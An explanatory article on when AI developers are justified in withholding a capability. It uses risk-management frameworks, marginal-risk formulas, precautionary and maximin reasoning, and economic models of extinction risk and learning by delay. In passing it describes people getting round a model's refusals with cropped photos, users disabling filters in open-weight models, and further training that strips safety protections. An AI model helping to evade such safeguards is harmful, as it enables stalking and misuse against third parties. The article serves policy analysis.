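# Declining to deploy an AI capability: when withholding is justified and what it costs

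## What does it mean to decline to deploy an AI capability?

Declining to deploy an AI capability means deciding not to build, use, release, or continue offering it because of its risks. The general term for this is abstention. Withholding is the form of abstention in which a company has developed a capability but does not release it to outsiders. The developer usually makes the decision, though a government can force it.

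The decision is hard because the capabilities that make a general-purpose model dangerous in some hands are often the ones that make it useful in others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of a language model, which people can use to correct grammar and translate, or to write phishing messages and spam. Withholding such a model prevents some fraud, but people also lose the benefits it would have brought, such as translated letters. These lost benefits are the opportunity cost of withholding it.

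### Abstention as a response to risk

Risk managers had terms for this choice before large language models existed. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management*, December 2025 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines four responses to a risk. An organisation accepts a risk when the risk is within the level it is willing to bear, and then only monitors it. It transfers a risk by sharing some of the consequences with another party, such as an insurer. It mitigates a risk by making the harm less likely or less severe, and it avoids a risk by ensuring that the harmful event does not happen.

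An example shows how the four differ. NIST calculates exposure to a risk as the total loss if the event happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens. A hypothetical product with a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage has an exposure of $500,000 a year. A company that accepts the risk keeps that exposure. A filter that halves the probability reduces it to $250,000. Insurance leaves the expected damage at $500,000 but changes who pays. Dropping the product reduces the exposure to zero, but users lose everything the product would have done for them. NIST therefore tells organisations to count the cost of the lost opportunity when they avoid a risk, and says avoidance may be the best option where no cost-effective method reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

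Abstention is a way of avoiding risk, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described in 2009 as deciding "not to start or continue with the activity" that creates the risk (quoted in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*). This covers both deciding not to train a model and taking an existing one off the market. ISO adds that treating one risk can create another. Abstention can do this because the people a careful developer turns away may go to a careless one.

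The vocabulary fits AI imperfectly because guidance on business risk mostly concerns losses to the business, whereas much of the harm from a released model falls on people who never dealt with the developer. A developer that "accepts" the risk of fraud does so largely on behalf of the people who may lose their savings. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) recognises that the risk remaining after treatment directly affects users and other individuals, and NIST wants developers to document that risk.

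That framework, which is voluntary and which NIST is now revising, treats a decision not to proceed as an ordinary outcome. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation makes the first "go/no-go decision", which covers whether to design a system at all, once it understands the system's setting and likely effects. After testing, it decides again whether development or deployment should proceed. For systems already in use, NIST wants procedures to deactivate those that perform inconsistently with their intended use, and to retire systems safely. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem.

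NIST's strongest guidance concerns AI systems that pose unacceptable risk, where serious harm is imminent or already happening, or where catastrophic risks are present. It tells organisations to safely stop developing and using these systems until they can adequately control the risks. NIST does not specify how much risk is unacceptable. Laws, industry norms and an organisation's own priorities all influence that level, and where no established guidelines exist, NIST asks the organisation to define a reasonable level itself. A developer with a new kind of capability therefore has to decide for itself when the risk is high enough to stop.

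### Where a developer can stop

"Not deploying" can mean different things, depending on how far the work has gone. Suppose a company's image model could learn to work out from an ordinary snapshot where the photographer was standing. Both mountain rescuers and stalkers would want this capability. The company could decline to proceed at any of nine points, ordered roughly from earliest to latest.

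1. Not researching the capability. The head of the laboratory turns down a proposal to study how software might match a photograph to a street.
2. Leaving the capability out of training. The company trains a general image model, but first strips location tags and street-level pictures from the training data.
3. Not training the model. The data and the design are ready, and the company cancels the training run.
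4. Not using the model internally. The company trains the model for a safety study, then locks it away from its own staff, including a security team that wants to trace threatening messages.
5. Not releasing the model. The security team gets to use it, and nobody outside the company does.
6. Releasing it to vetted users only. Rescue services and a few newsrooms receive accounts after a background check.
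7. Keeping it out of one country. The service opens to the public, except in a state whose police use photographs of protests to find the protesters' homes.
8. Refusing particular uses. Anyone may ask about a mountain or a beach, but the model declines when the picture shows a private house.
9. Withdrawing the capability. Stalkers discover that cropped pictures get past the refusals, and the company switches the feature off.

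Stopping early prevents more, because a company that never trains the model has nothing that a thief could steal or an employee could leak. But the company also has the least evidence at that stage. NIST notes that measuring a risk early in a system's life may give a different result from measuring it later, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use. A company that rejects the research proposal never finds out whether the skill would have worked well enough to help a rescuer or a stalker. Getting better evidence would mean building the capability, which could then be stolen or leaked.

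Outsiders may not hear about an abstention at any of the first five points. Solaiman describes "fully closed" systems, whose parts are inaccessible to anyone outside the developer, or even outside one group within it. At the extreme, only that group knows the system exists. The public record of abstention therefore over-represents decisions that developers chose to announce.

A developer that vets users, excludes a country or refuses certain uses is only partly abstaining. It avoids the risk from the people, places or requests it shuts out, but only mitigates the risk from the capability as a whole. Solaiman warns that a developer that vets its users still makes critical decisions that concentrate power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators instead run the tiers of access and sort users by purpose, from learning to frontier work.

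### Capability, model and product

A capability is something a system can do, such as working out where a photograph was taken. A model is the very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces and a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A product is what customers use, and it combines the model with an interface, a price, filters and terms of use.

One model can be used in several products at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the AI supply chain, describes how a company can build a model into its own software and also sell outsiders access to it. Its example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered both through a web application called DreamStudio and as a download. If Stability AI had closed DreamStudio, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have had all of its capabilities.

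One model also has many capabilities, and a developer cannot simply remove just one. The invented company's model can place a photograph because it recognises road signs, roof tiles and types of tree. The same knowledge lets it describe a street to a blind user or sort a museum's unlabelled slides. If the company withholds the model, the blind user and the museum lose access as well as the stalker. If it releases the model and blocks only the dangerous requests, the skill remains in the weights, and anyone who gets round the block can use it. A developer worried about one capability can therefore end up withholding all of them.

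A developer can also release or withhold more than the model itself. Solaiman sorts the parts of an AI system into the model, material that helps outsiders judge its risks (such as test results or documentation of the training data), and material that helps them reproduce it (such as the training code and a technical paper). If a company kept its weights secret but published the training code and a technical paper, a well-funded rival might need little else to reproduce the model, and withholding the weights would only give the company a head start. The company could instead publish only its test results, so that outsiders learn about the danger without learning how to build the model.

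Even when a capability is fully released, not everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it. Few people can run a free model that needs a rack of specialised chips, but many more could use the same model through a chat window. A developer can therefore spread a capability much further by making it easier to use, without making a new decision about release.

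### Hosted access and open weights

Solaiman divides release options into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. The second level is an odd fit because it describes timing, while the others describe the access outsiders have, so a developer can stage a hosted release as easily as a downloadable one. For abstention, the important distinction is whether the model stays on servers the developer controls or outsiders get a copy.

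Hosted access, which here includes access through an API, keeps the model on those servers. Users send requests and receive only the model's answers. Because every request passes through a point the developer controls, the developer can screen requests, cap how many each user may send, keep a log and close accounts. Policy researchers call this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises as using a controlled interface to enforce the developer's rules, monitor use and revoke access.

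With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, train it further and pass it on. Solaiman observes that developers struggle to track misuse of downloadable models, and that users can more easily weaken or disable content filters. Vetting the people who download a model helps only somewhat, because researchers share files within their circles and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor this. Solaiman still considers vetting a useful barrier.

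A developer that regrets releasing a hosted model can shut off access the same day. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own copy, but every other copy will keep working. A developer can therefore start with hosted access and publish the weights at any time, but it cannot return to hosted-only access afterward.

Even with a hosted model, a developer can't fully reverse deployment. Shutting down the service stops future requests, but a stalker who has already used it to find an address still has the address. If the weights are stolen or leaked, people can also run the model without the service, so shutting it down no longer stops them. Hosting also restricts what well-intentioned outside researchers can examine. Downloadable models support more robust research, and Solaiman finds that greater openness makes audits easier.

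### Delay, safeguards and thresholds

A delay is abstention that lasts until a set date or until a condition is met. NIST's advice to stop "until risks can be sufficiently managed" is one example. Another is staged release, in which a developer first releases weaker versions or serves fewer people, then widens access over time. Solaiman finds no standard length for the stages and says substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

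A delay can be hard to tell from a refusal. A developer that promises to release a model "when it is safe" but names no test of safety hasn't committed itself to anything. Fast progress in the field also blurs the difference. If a company holds a model back for a year and a better one arrives in the meantime, the old model may never come out, but the newer model has the same capability, so the capability itself was only delayed.

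The line between declining to deploy a capability and adding safeguards is also unclear. A safeguard lowers the risk of a model that people are already using. It may be a refusal that the developer trained into the model, a classifier (a second program that checks requests and answers), or human monitoring of accounts. In principle this is mitigation, since the developer offers the capability and tries to prevent its harmful uses. But the invented company's refusal to locate private houses is both a safeguard on the model and abstention from one use of it.

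Filters are also imprecise. Solaiman notes that a filter may fail to distinguish sexual content from nonsexual nudity, or consensual material from non-consensual. A developer that sets such a filter strictly will turn away legitimate users, just as it would by withholding the feature. Deciding what to call a measure is less informative than asking how many harmful requests it stops, how many harmless ones it also stops, and how much of the harm people could still do with other tools.

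Some developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The invented company might rule that once its model can locate half the photographs in a test set to within a hundred metres, no outsider may use it until professional testers have tried and failed to get round its refusals. Such a threshold is based on what a model can do rather than the harm it causes, so it is useful only to the extent that the test results predict harm.

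## When do the harms of a release outweigh its benefits?

A developer can weigh the harms of a release against its benefits by estimating its net value:

net value of release = B − (p1 − p0) × L

B is the benefit of the release and L is the loss if a disaster happens. The probability of the disaster is p1 if the developer releases the model and p0 if it does not. A positive result means releasing the model is better than withholding it. The formula builds on NIST's measure of exposure, but it also includes the benefit and subtracts the risk that would exist without the release.

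Suppose a new model is unusually good at reading and repairing software, and would save engineers $300 million of work a month. Attackers could also use it to break into the computers that run a country's power grid, which would cause $200 billion of damage. The chance of such an attack in a given month is 0.1% without the model and 0.3% with it. The release therefore adds 0.2 percentage points to the monthly risk. The expected cost is 0.2% of $200 billion, or $400 million a month, which is $100 million more than the benefit.

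### Marginal risk

The difference p1 − p0 is the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If the developer used p1 alone, it would attribute $600 million a month in expected damage to the release. But attackers with older tools would cause $200 million of that even if the developer withheld the model.

Marginal risk can also be negative. If engineers used the model to fix the grid's software before attackers found the flaws, the monthly chance of an attack might fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. The release would then prevent $40 million of expected damage a month, on top of the work it saved.

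*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to assess open-weight models, with a method adapted from computer security. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, because a lone hacker and a government would use the same model differently. The analyst then works out how much of the harm already happens without open models and what defences exist against it, before looking for evidence that open models make the harm worse. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

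When they applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, they found the analysis incomplete in six. The findings of those six could still be correct, but the studies did not show that open models had increased the risk. For example, a study might establish that a model gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen without checking whether the same facts are on Wikipedia.

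Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the use of open models to find software flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Their judgement therefore applies to the models of early 2024, and a developer with a stronger model would have to repeat the analysis.

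The method helps an analyst estimate p1 − p0, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it does not weigh the marginal risk against the benefits of release, count the opportunity cost of withholding, or cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

Estimating p0, the baseline without AI, takes a lot of work even for familiar crimes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from how often similar events have happened, adds historical case studies and incident reports, and has a specialist review each scenario. For a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system, there is no history of the same event without AI, so the method has no comparable baseline to subtract.

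According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools. Even a careful comparison made at release can become outdated, because people may later train the model further and weaken its safety protections.

### Which baseline?

"The risk without the release" can mean several things. The developer could compare its model with a world with only 2023 technology, with its own previous model, or with the most dangerous model anyone has released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The choice can decide the result. If a rival released a similar model last month, the new one may add 0.2 points to the risk of 2023 but almost nothing to the risk of today.

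Critics of marginal risk worry most about this moving baseline. Each model can look safe compared with the one before while the total risk keeps growing. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this to a frog in slowly heating water, and recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk before they measure any added risk. That is hard at present. The report's second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), listed the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk among the limitations of companies' safety policies.

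The full formula is less vulnerable to this problem than a limit on marginal risk alone. Suppose ten releases each add 0.05 points to the chance of the grid attack. Each has an expected cost of $100 million a month, so it passes only if its benefits exceed that amount. If all ten pass, their combined benefits exceed their combined cost of $1 billion a month. But a regulator who approved every release that added less than 0.1 points, whatever its benefits, would approve all ten even if they were worthless. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that attacks the whole idea, points out that a developer can get under any such limit by taking smaller steps.

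The formula breaks down when several developers include one another in their baselines. A commenter on the same post gave an example with three companies, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system. The first such system decides everyone's fate and has a 90% chance of being deadly. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with all three companies and 86.4% with two, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. The commenter was correcting the post's claim that one developer's share would be about a third of the total, but the example also shows that the three companies together would count less than 9 percentage points of a risk of more than 89%.

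*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed them to lower their safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without comparable protection. The two companies reasoned that lowering their safeguards would then add little risk.

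Williams and colleagues accept that this can be true, but only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely because the two models may have different strengths. The reasoning is even weaker for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. A company may also misjudge its rival's capabilities and safeguards, which it can see only from outside.

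They compare the situation to that of a person who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. However much rivals' behaviour should affect its decision, a developer can at least report its marginal risk against both a fixed baseline and the current one. It should also give the increase in absolute terms because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

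### Comparing partial releases

Releasing the software model to everyone would lose $100 million a month, so withholding it is better than a full release. But the developer could also add safeguards that halve the added risk and keep 90% of the benefit, or restrict access to vetted engineers, which would keep 40% of the benefit and 5% of the added risk.

| Option | Monthly benefit | Added monthly chance of disaster | Expected monthly cost | Net value |
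|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full release | $300 million | 0.2 points | $400 million | −$100 million |
| Release with safeguards | $270 million | 0.1 points | $200 million | +$70 million |
| Restricted access | $120 million | 0.01 points | $20 million | +$100 million |

Restricted access is the best choice, even though it gives up more than half of the benefit. Justifying withholding the capability entirely therefore requires showing that this is better than the best partial release, not just that full release would do more harm than good.

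The example also shows why the developer should count only the risk of attack that the release adds (p1 − p0), not the total risk (p1). With safeguards, the total chance of an attack is 0.2%, which has an expected cost of $400 million. A developer that compared this with the $270 million benefit would reject the release, although releasing is better than withholding by $70 million a month.

The ranking depends on the estimates. If the disaster would cost less than $30 billion, full release would be best. Release with safeguards would be best between $30 billion and about $167 billion, and restricted access between about $167 billion and $1.2 trillion. Withholding the model from everyone would be best only above $1.2 trillion. If vetting let through more than an eighth of the added risk, instead of a twentieth, release with safeguards would be better than restricted access even for a $200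 billion disaster.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculation requires a value for p1 − p0, but there may be no good way to estimate it for a new capability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses "uncertainty" for cases in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may be one.

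A rough range is sometimes enough to make a decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology has costs of $500 million and benefits somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake even at the low end of that range. This is called breakeven analysis, and it also works for the software model. Full release breaks even when it adds 0.15 percentage points to the monthly chance of disaster, because 0.15% of $200 billion is $300 million. If experts can say only that the added risk is between 0.01 and 1 point, they can't tell whether full release is worthwhile. But they can rule out not releasing it at all, because restricted access is better than no release as long as full release would add less than 1.2 points.

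If the range is too wide even for this, one alternative is to treat every probability as equally likely. Sunstein rejects that as arbitrary, because not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think they are equal.

The precautionary principle is a more common answer, and it has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the Wingspread version, a developer would have to show that its model was safe before releasing it.

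Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Inaction also carries risks, so a regulator who had to avoid every step that might cause harm could neither allow an activity nor forbid it. Releasing the software model may help someone attack the grid, while withholding it may leave a flaw in place that an attacker later finds with other tools. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing what we have more than missing an equal gain. It leads people to notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it.

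Sunstein himself developed one reply to this objection, which is to reserve precaution for the worst harms. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. For irreversible harms, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators who lack information pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later, which is an argument for the value of delay.

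With this restriction, the principle no longer treats the loss of an ordinary benefit like a catastrophe, so it can favour one course over another. It still doesn't favour either course when both could lead to catastrophe. For example, a biology model might help someone make a pandemic virus, but it might also help stop the next natural one.

Maximin is a stricter rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, ignoring the probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates it with two options. The first leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the second to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the probabilities, most people would take the second.

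Gardiner's defence of the rule relies on three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The chooser must be unable to assign reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and must face alternatives whose worst outcome they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. A company deciding whether to release a video filter that might somehow enable a catastrophe could meet all of these conditions, because nobody needs the filter very much. But if the company had a model that might lead to a cure for cancer, it could not claim to care little about the gains.

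Strictly applied, maximin also leads to the strange conclusion that the developer should release the software model. Attackers might bring down the grid without the model, so withholding it has the same worst outcome, a $200 billion disaster, and also forgoes the $300 million a month of saved work. Maximin supports withholding only when release makes possible a disaster that could not happen otherwise, which is rarely true if other developers are close behind.

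Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he finds it attractive under some conditions. Removing the worst case may be dangerous or expensive, and it may give up enormous benefits. For a developer that cannot estimate the probabilities, his objections and Gardiner's conditions lead to much the same advice, which is to give up the gains to avoid the worst case when the gains are small, and otherwise to look for a partial release that avoids most of the danger.

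### When the loss could be everyone

Human extinction poses a different problem, because L becomes so large that it dominates the calculation. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, which puts the value of about 340 million American lives at $3.4 quadrillion. A model whose benefits are worth $300 million a month would then be worth releasing only if it added less than about one in 11 million to the monthly chance of killing all those people, a probability too small for any test of a model to measure.

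This result holds even if we count only people who have already been born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Also counting all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present one, and they think democratic governments cannot base policy on that.

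But advanced AI might also bring benefits far larger than $300 million a month. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a model to compare gains and losses on this scale. In the simplest version, the economy grows 10% a year while AI is in use and not at all otherwise, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the higher standard of living if humanity survives.

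Jones compares the costs and benefits of one more year. The benefit is growth of g, here 10% of consumption. The cost is the extinction risk δ multiplied by v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Society should keep running the AI as long as δ × v is less than g, and stop when

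v = g / δ

As people get richer, v rises, because they have a better life to lose and an extra dollar adds less to it. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, it should stop when v reaches 5, and since v is already 6, it should never turn the AI on.

At a 1% risk, the answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

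With γ at 1, consumption must grow about 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with about a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after consumption grows by just 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. With γ at 3, society stops after about two and a half years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

In a second version, society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts AI, and the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking for different benefits, including an immediate jump to infinite consumption.

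| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. This is because when γ is above 1, consumption can only make a year of life so good, and rich countries are already fairly close to that limit. But if AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk is more than 25% even when γ is 3, because people are trading a risk of death for more years of life.

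Jones describes the extinction risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and uses them to show which assumptions matter, not to estimate how much risk is acceptable in the real world. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones notes that adopting their view could lower the acceptable risk.

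Some of the results change when the assumptions become more realistic. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year to the simple version. Switching the AI off then means giving up less, and in one case the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15.

Jones's two versions also leave out safeguards, so society can only choose whether to use the AI, much like the developer who considers only full release. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. After allowing for the chance that the spending achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1% of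 GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

### When other people bear the harm

A single decision-maker chooses for everyone in Jones's model, but real people would choose differently from one another. Extra income is worth more to poor people, so they might accept more risk for growth than rich people would. SIEPR's article about the research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, reports Jones's concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

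The entrepreneurs' costs and benefits also differ from society's. Suppose the company behind the software model earns a fifth of the benefit, or $60 million a month from full release, and would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $190 billion. For its owners, the expected cost of full release is only $20 million a month, which leaves a profit of $40 million. Release with safeguards would earn them $44 million, and restricted access $23 million. Restricted access is therefore the best option for society but the least profitable for the company. If the safeguards cost more than $4 million a month to run, the company would earn the most from full release, which costs society $100 million a month.

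Adding up harms and benefits across everyone can obscure who is harmed. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models pose a considerable marginal risk because people use them to make sexual images of others without their consent. People could already do this with Photoshop, but open models let users with no special skill make such images of a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them. The harm falls on the people pictured, often women, who may never have used an image model.

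If the developer of an image model subtracts the suffering of a few thousand victims from the enjoyment of millions of users, the result may be positive. In that case, the users could compensate the victims and still be better off, but the victims don't actually receive anything. The developer could give the victims' losses extra weight, but it would have to choose that weight on moral grounds because it can't be derived from estimates of B, L or the probabilities.

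## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

The calculations above assume that a developer decides once, using what it knows that day. Often it can also wait, learn more about the model and decide later. People go without the benefits in the meantime, but waiting can still be the better choice if nobody can undo a release.

### Option value

Economists first worked this out for wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there if people turn out not to care about it, but once it floods the valley, it cannot get it back if people turn out to care a great deal. New knowledge is therefore useful only to a government that has waited. Waiting can be right even when the dam's expected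 benefits exceed its expected costs, and even if the government does not mind risk.

The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. It is a kind of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

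Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should build only if the factory will earn enough to cover both its cost and the value of the option.

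### The software model over two years

The software model from the previous section brought $300 million a month in benefits and $400 million in expected harm. Suppose the $400 million reflects a 50% chance that the model is dangerous and causes $800 million of expected harm a month, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. A better model will replace it in 24 months. For simplicity, assume the company cannot add safeguards or vet its users.

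The company could publish the weights today, which nobody can undo. It could wait three months for tests that settle whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is harmless. Or it could open a hosted service today and shut it down after three months if the model proves dangerous.

| Option | If harmless | If dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish the weights now | +$7,200 million | −$12,000 million | −$2,400 million |
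| Test for three months first | +$6,300 million | $0 | +$3,150 million |
| Hosted release, with a review after three months | +$7,200 million | −$1,500 million | +$2,850 million |

Waiting is the best option here, but publishing at once was a bad choice anyway. Option value matters more when publishing looks good. If a dangerous model caused only $500 million of harm a month, publishing the weights now would have a positive expected value of $1,200 million, but testing first would be worth more, at $3,150 million. The hosted release would be slightly better than either, at $3,300 million, because three months of a dangerous model would do less harm.

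Each extra month of testing costs the company $150 million on average, because half the time it is holding back a harmless model. With the original figures, testing is worse than the hosted release if it takes more than five months. Even if the tests never fail a harmless model, they must catch more than 40% of dangerous ones for waiting to be worthwhile, and about 94% for waiting to beat the hosted release.

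If the company learns nothing from testing the capability without releasing it, it will face the same bad gamble in three months and decline it again. Waiting is then worth zero, and the hosted release is the best option.

But the hosted release is worth $2,850 million only if three months of use reveal whether the model is dangerous. They might if the harm were steady fraud, but in this example it is an added 0.4% chance each month of a $200 billion attack on the power grid. Even if the model is dangerous, three months of release will lead to such an attack only about 1.2% of the time. Three months without an attack therefore lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 49.7%. The expected harm is still almost $400 million a month, so the company should shut the service down, having lost $300 million. The release would look worthwhile only after more than ten years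 without an attack.

Near misses could help reveal whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model also has a 40% chance each month of leading to a failed attack that the company can trace, and a harmless model never does. Three months of release would then have a 78% chance of exposing a dangerous model. If the company shut the service down after any near miss in those months and otherwise kept it running, the hosted release would be worth about $1,700 million. A company that wants to learn from a release therefore needs to look for failed attacks as well as successful ones, which requires logs and people to read them.

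### Why two economic models give different advice

Economists have asked the same question about AI as a whole and reached conflicting answers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour slow adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and they suffer more damage the more capable the technology has become.

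A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the extra output grows, so more sectors switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

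In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors get stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

It can be right to adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. First, its misuse does more damage. Second, rapid growth puts most of the technology's value far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little of it, while a disaster could ruin everything that follows. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to speed up adoption.

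The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on the example's starting point. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies are equally productive at first, so a sector gains nothing by switching early. By their formula, no sector should adopt the slower-growing version for about the first 18 years. A technology that was already much more useful than the old one would justify earlier adoption.

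Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite advice for technologies that people can abandon. In his model there are two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. A regulator who adopts AI everywhere in the first period finds out whether it is harmful, and drops it if so. This is worth doing when

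b − μd + w(1 − μ)b > 0

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and w is the weight of the second period compared with the first. The term b − μd is the expected result of the trial. The rest is the benefit of continuing if the news is good.

The hosted release of the software model has the same structure, with a first period of three months and a second seven times as long. Under the formula, the release is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 83%. Without learning, the threshold would be 37.5%. The opportunity to learn can therefore justify releasing a model that the company expects to do more harm than good in the first three months.

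Gans traces the disagreement to one assumption about learning. In his main model, regulators learn only when people use AI, and learn more when more people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument about wilderness rests on the same assumption. They call it independent learning, because information about the consequences of development arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

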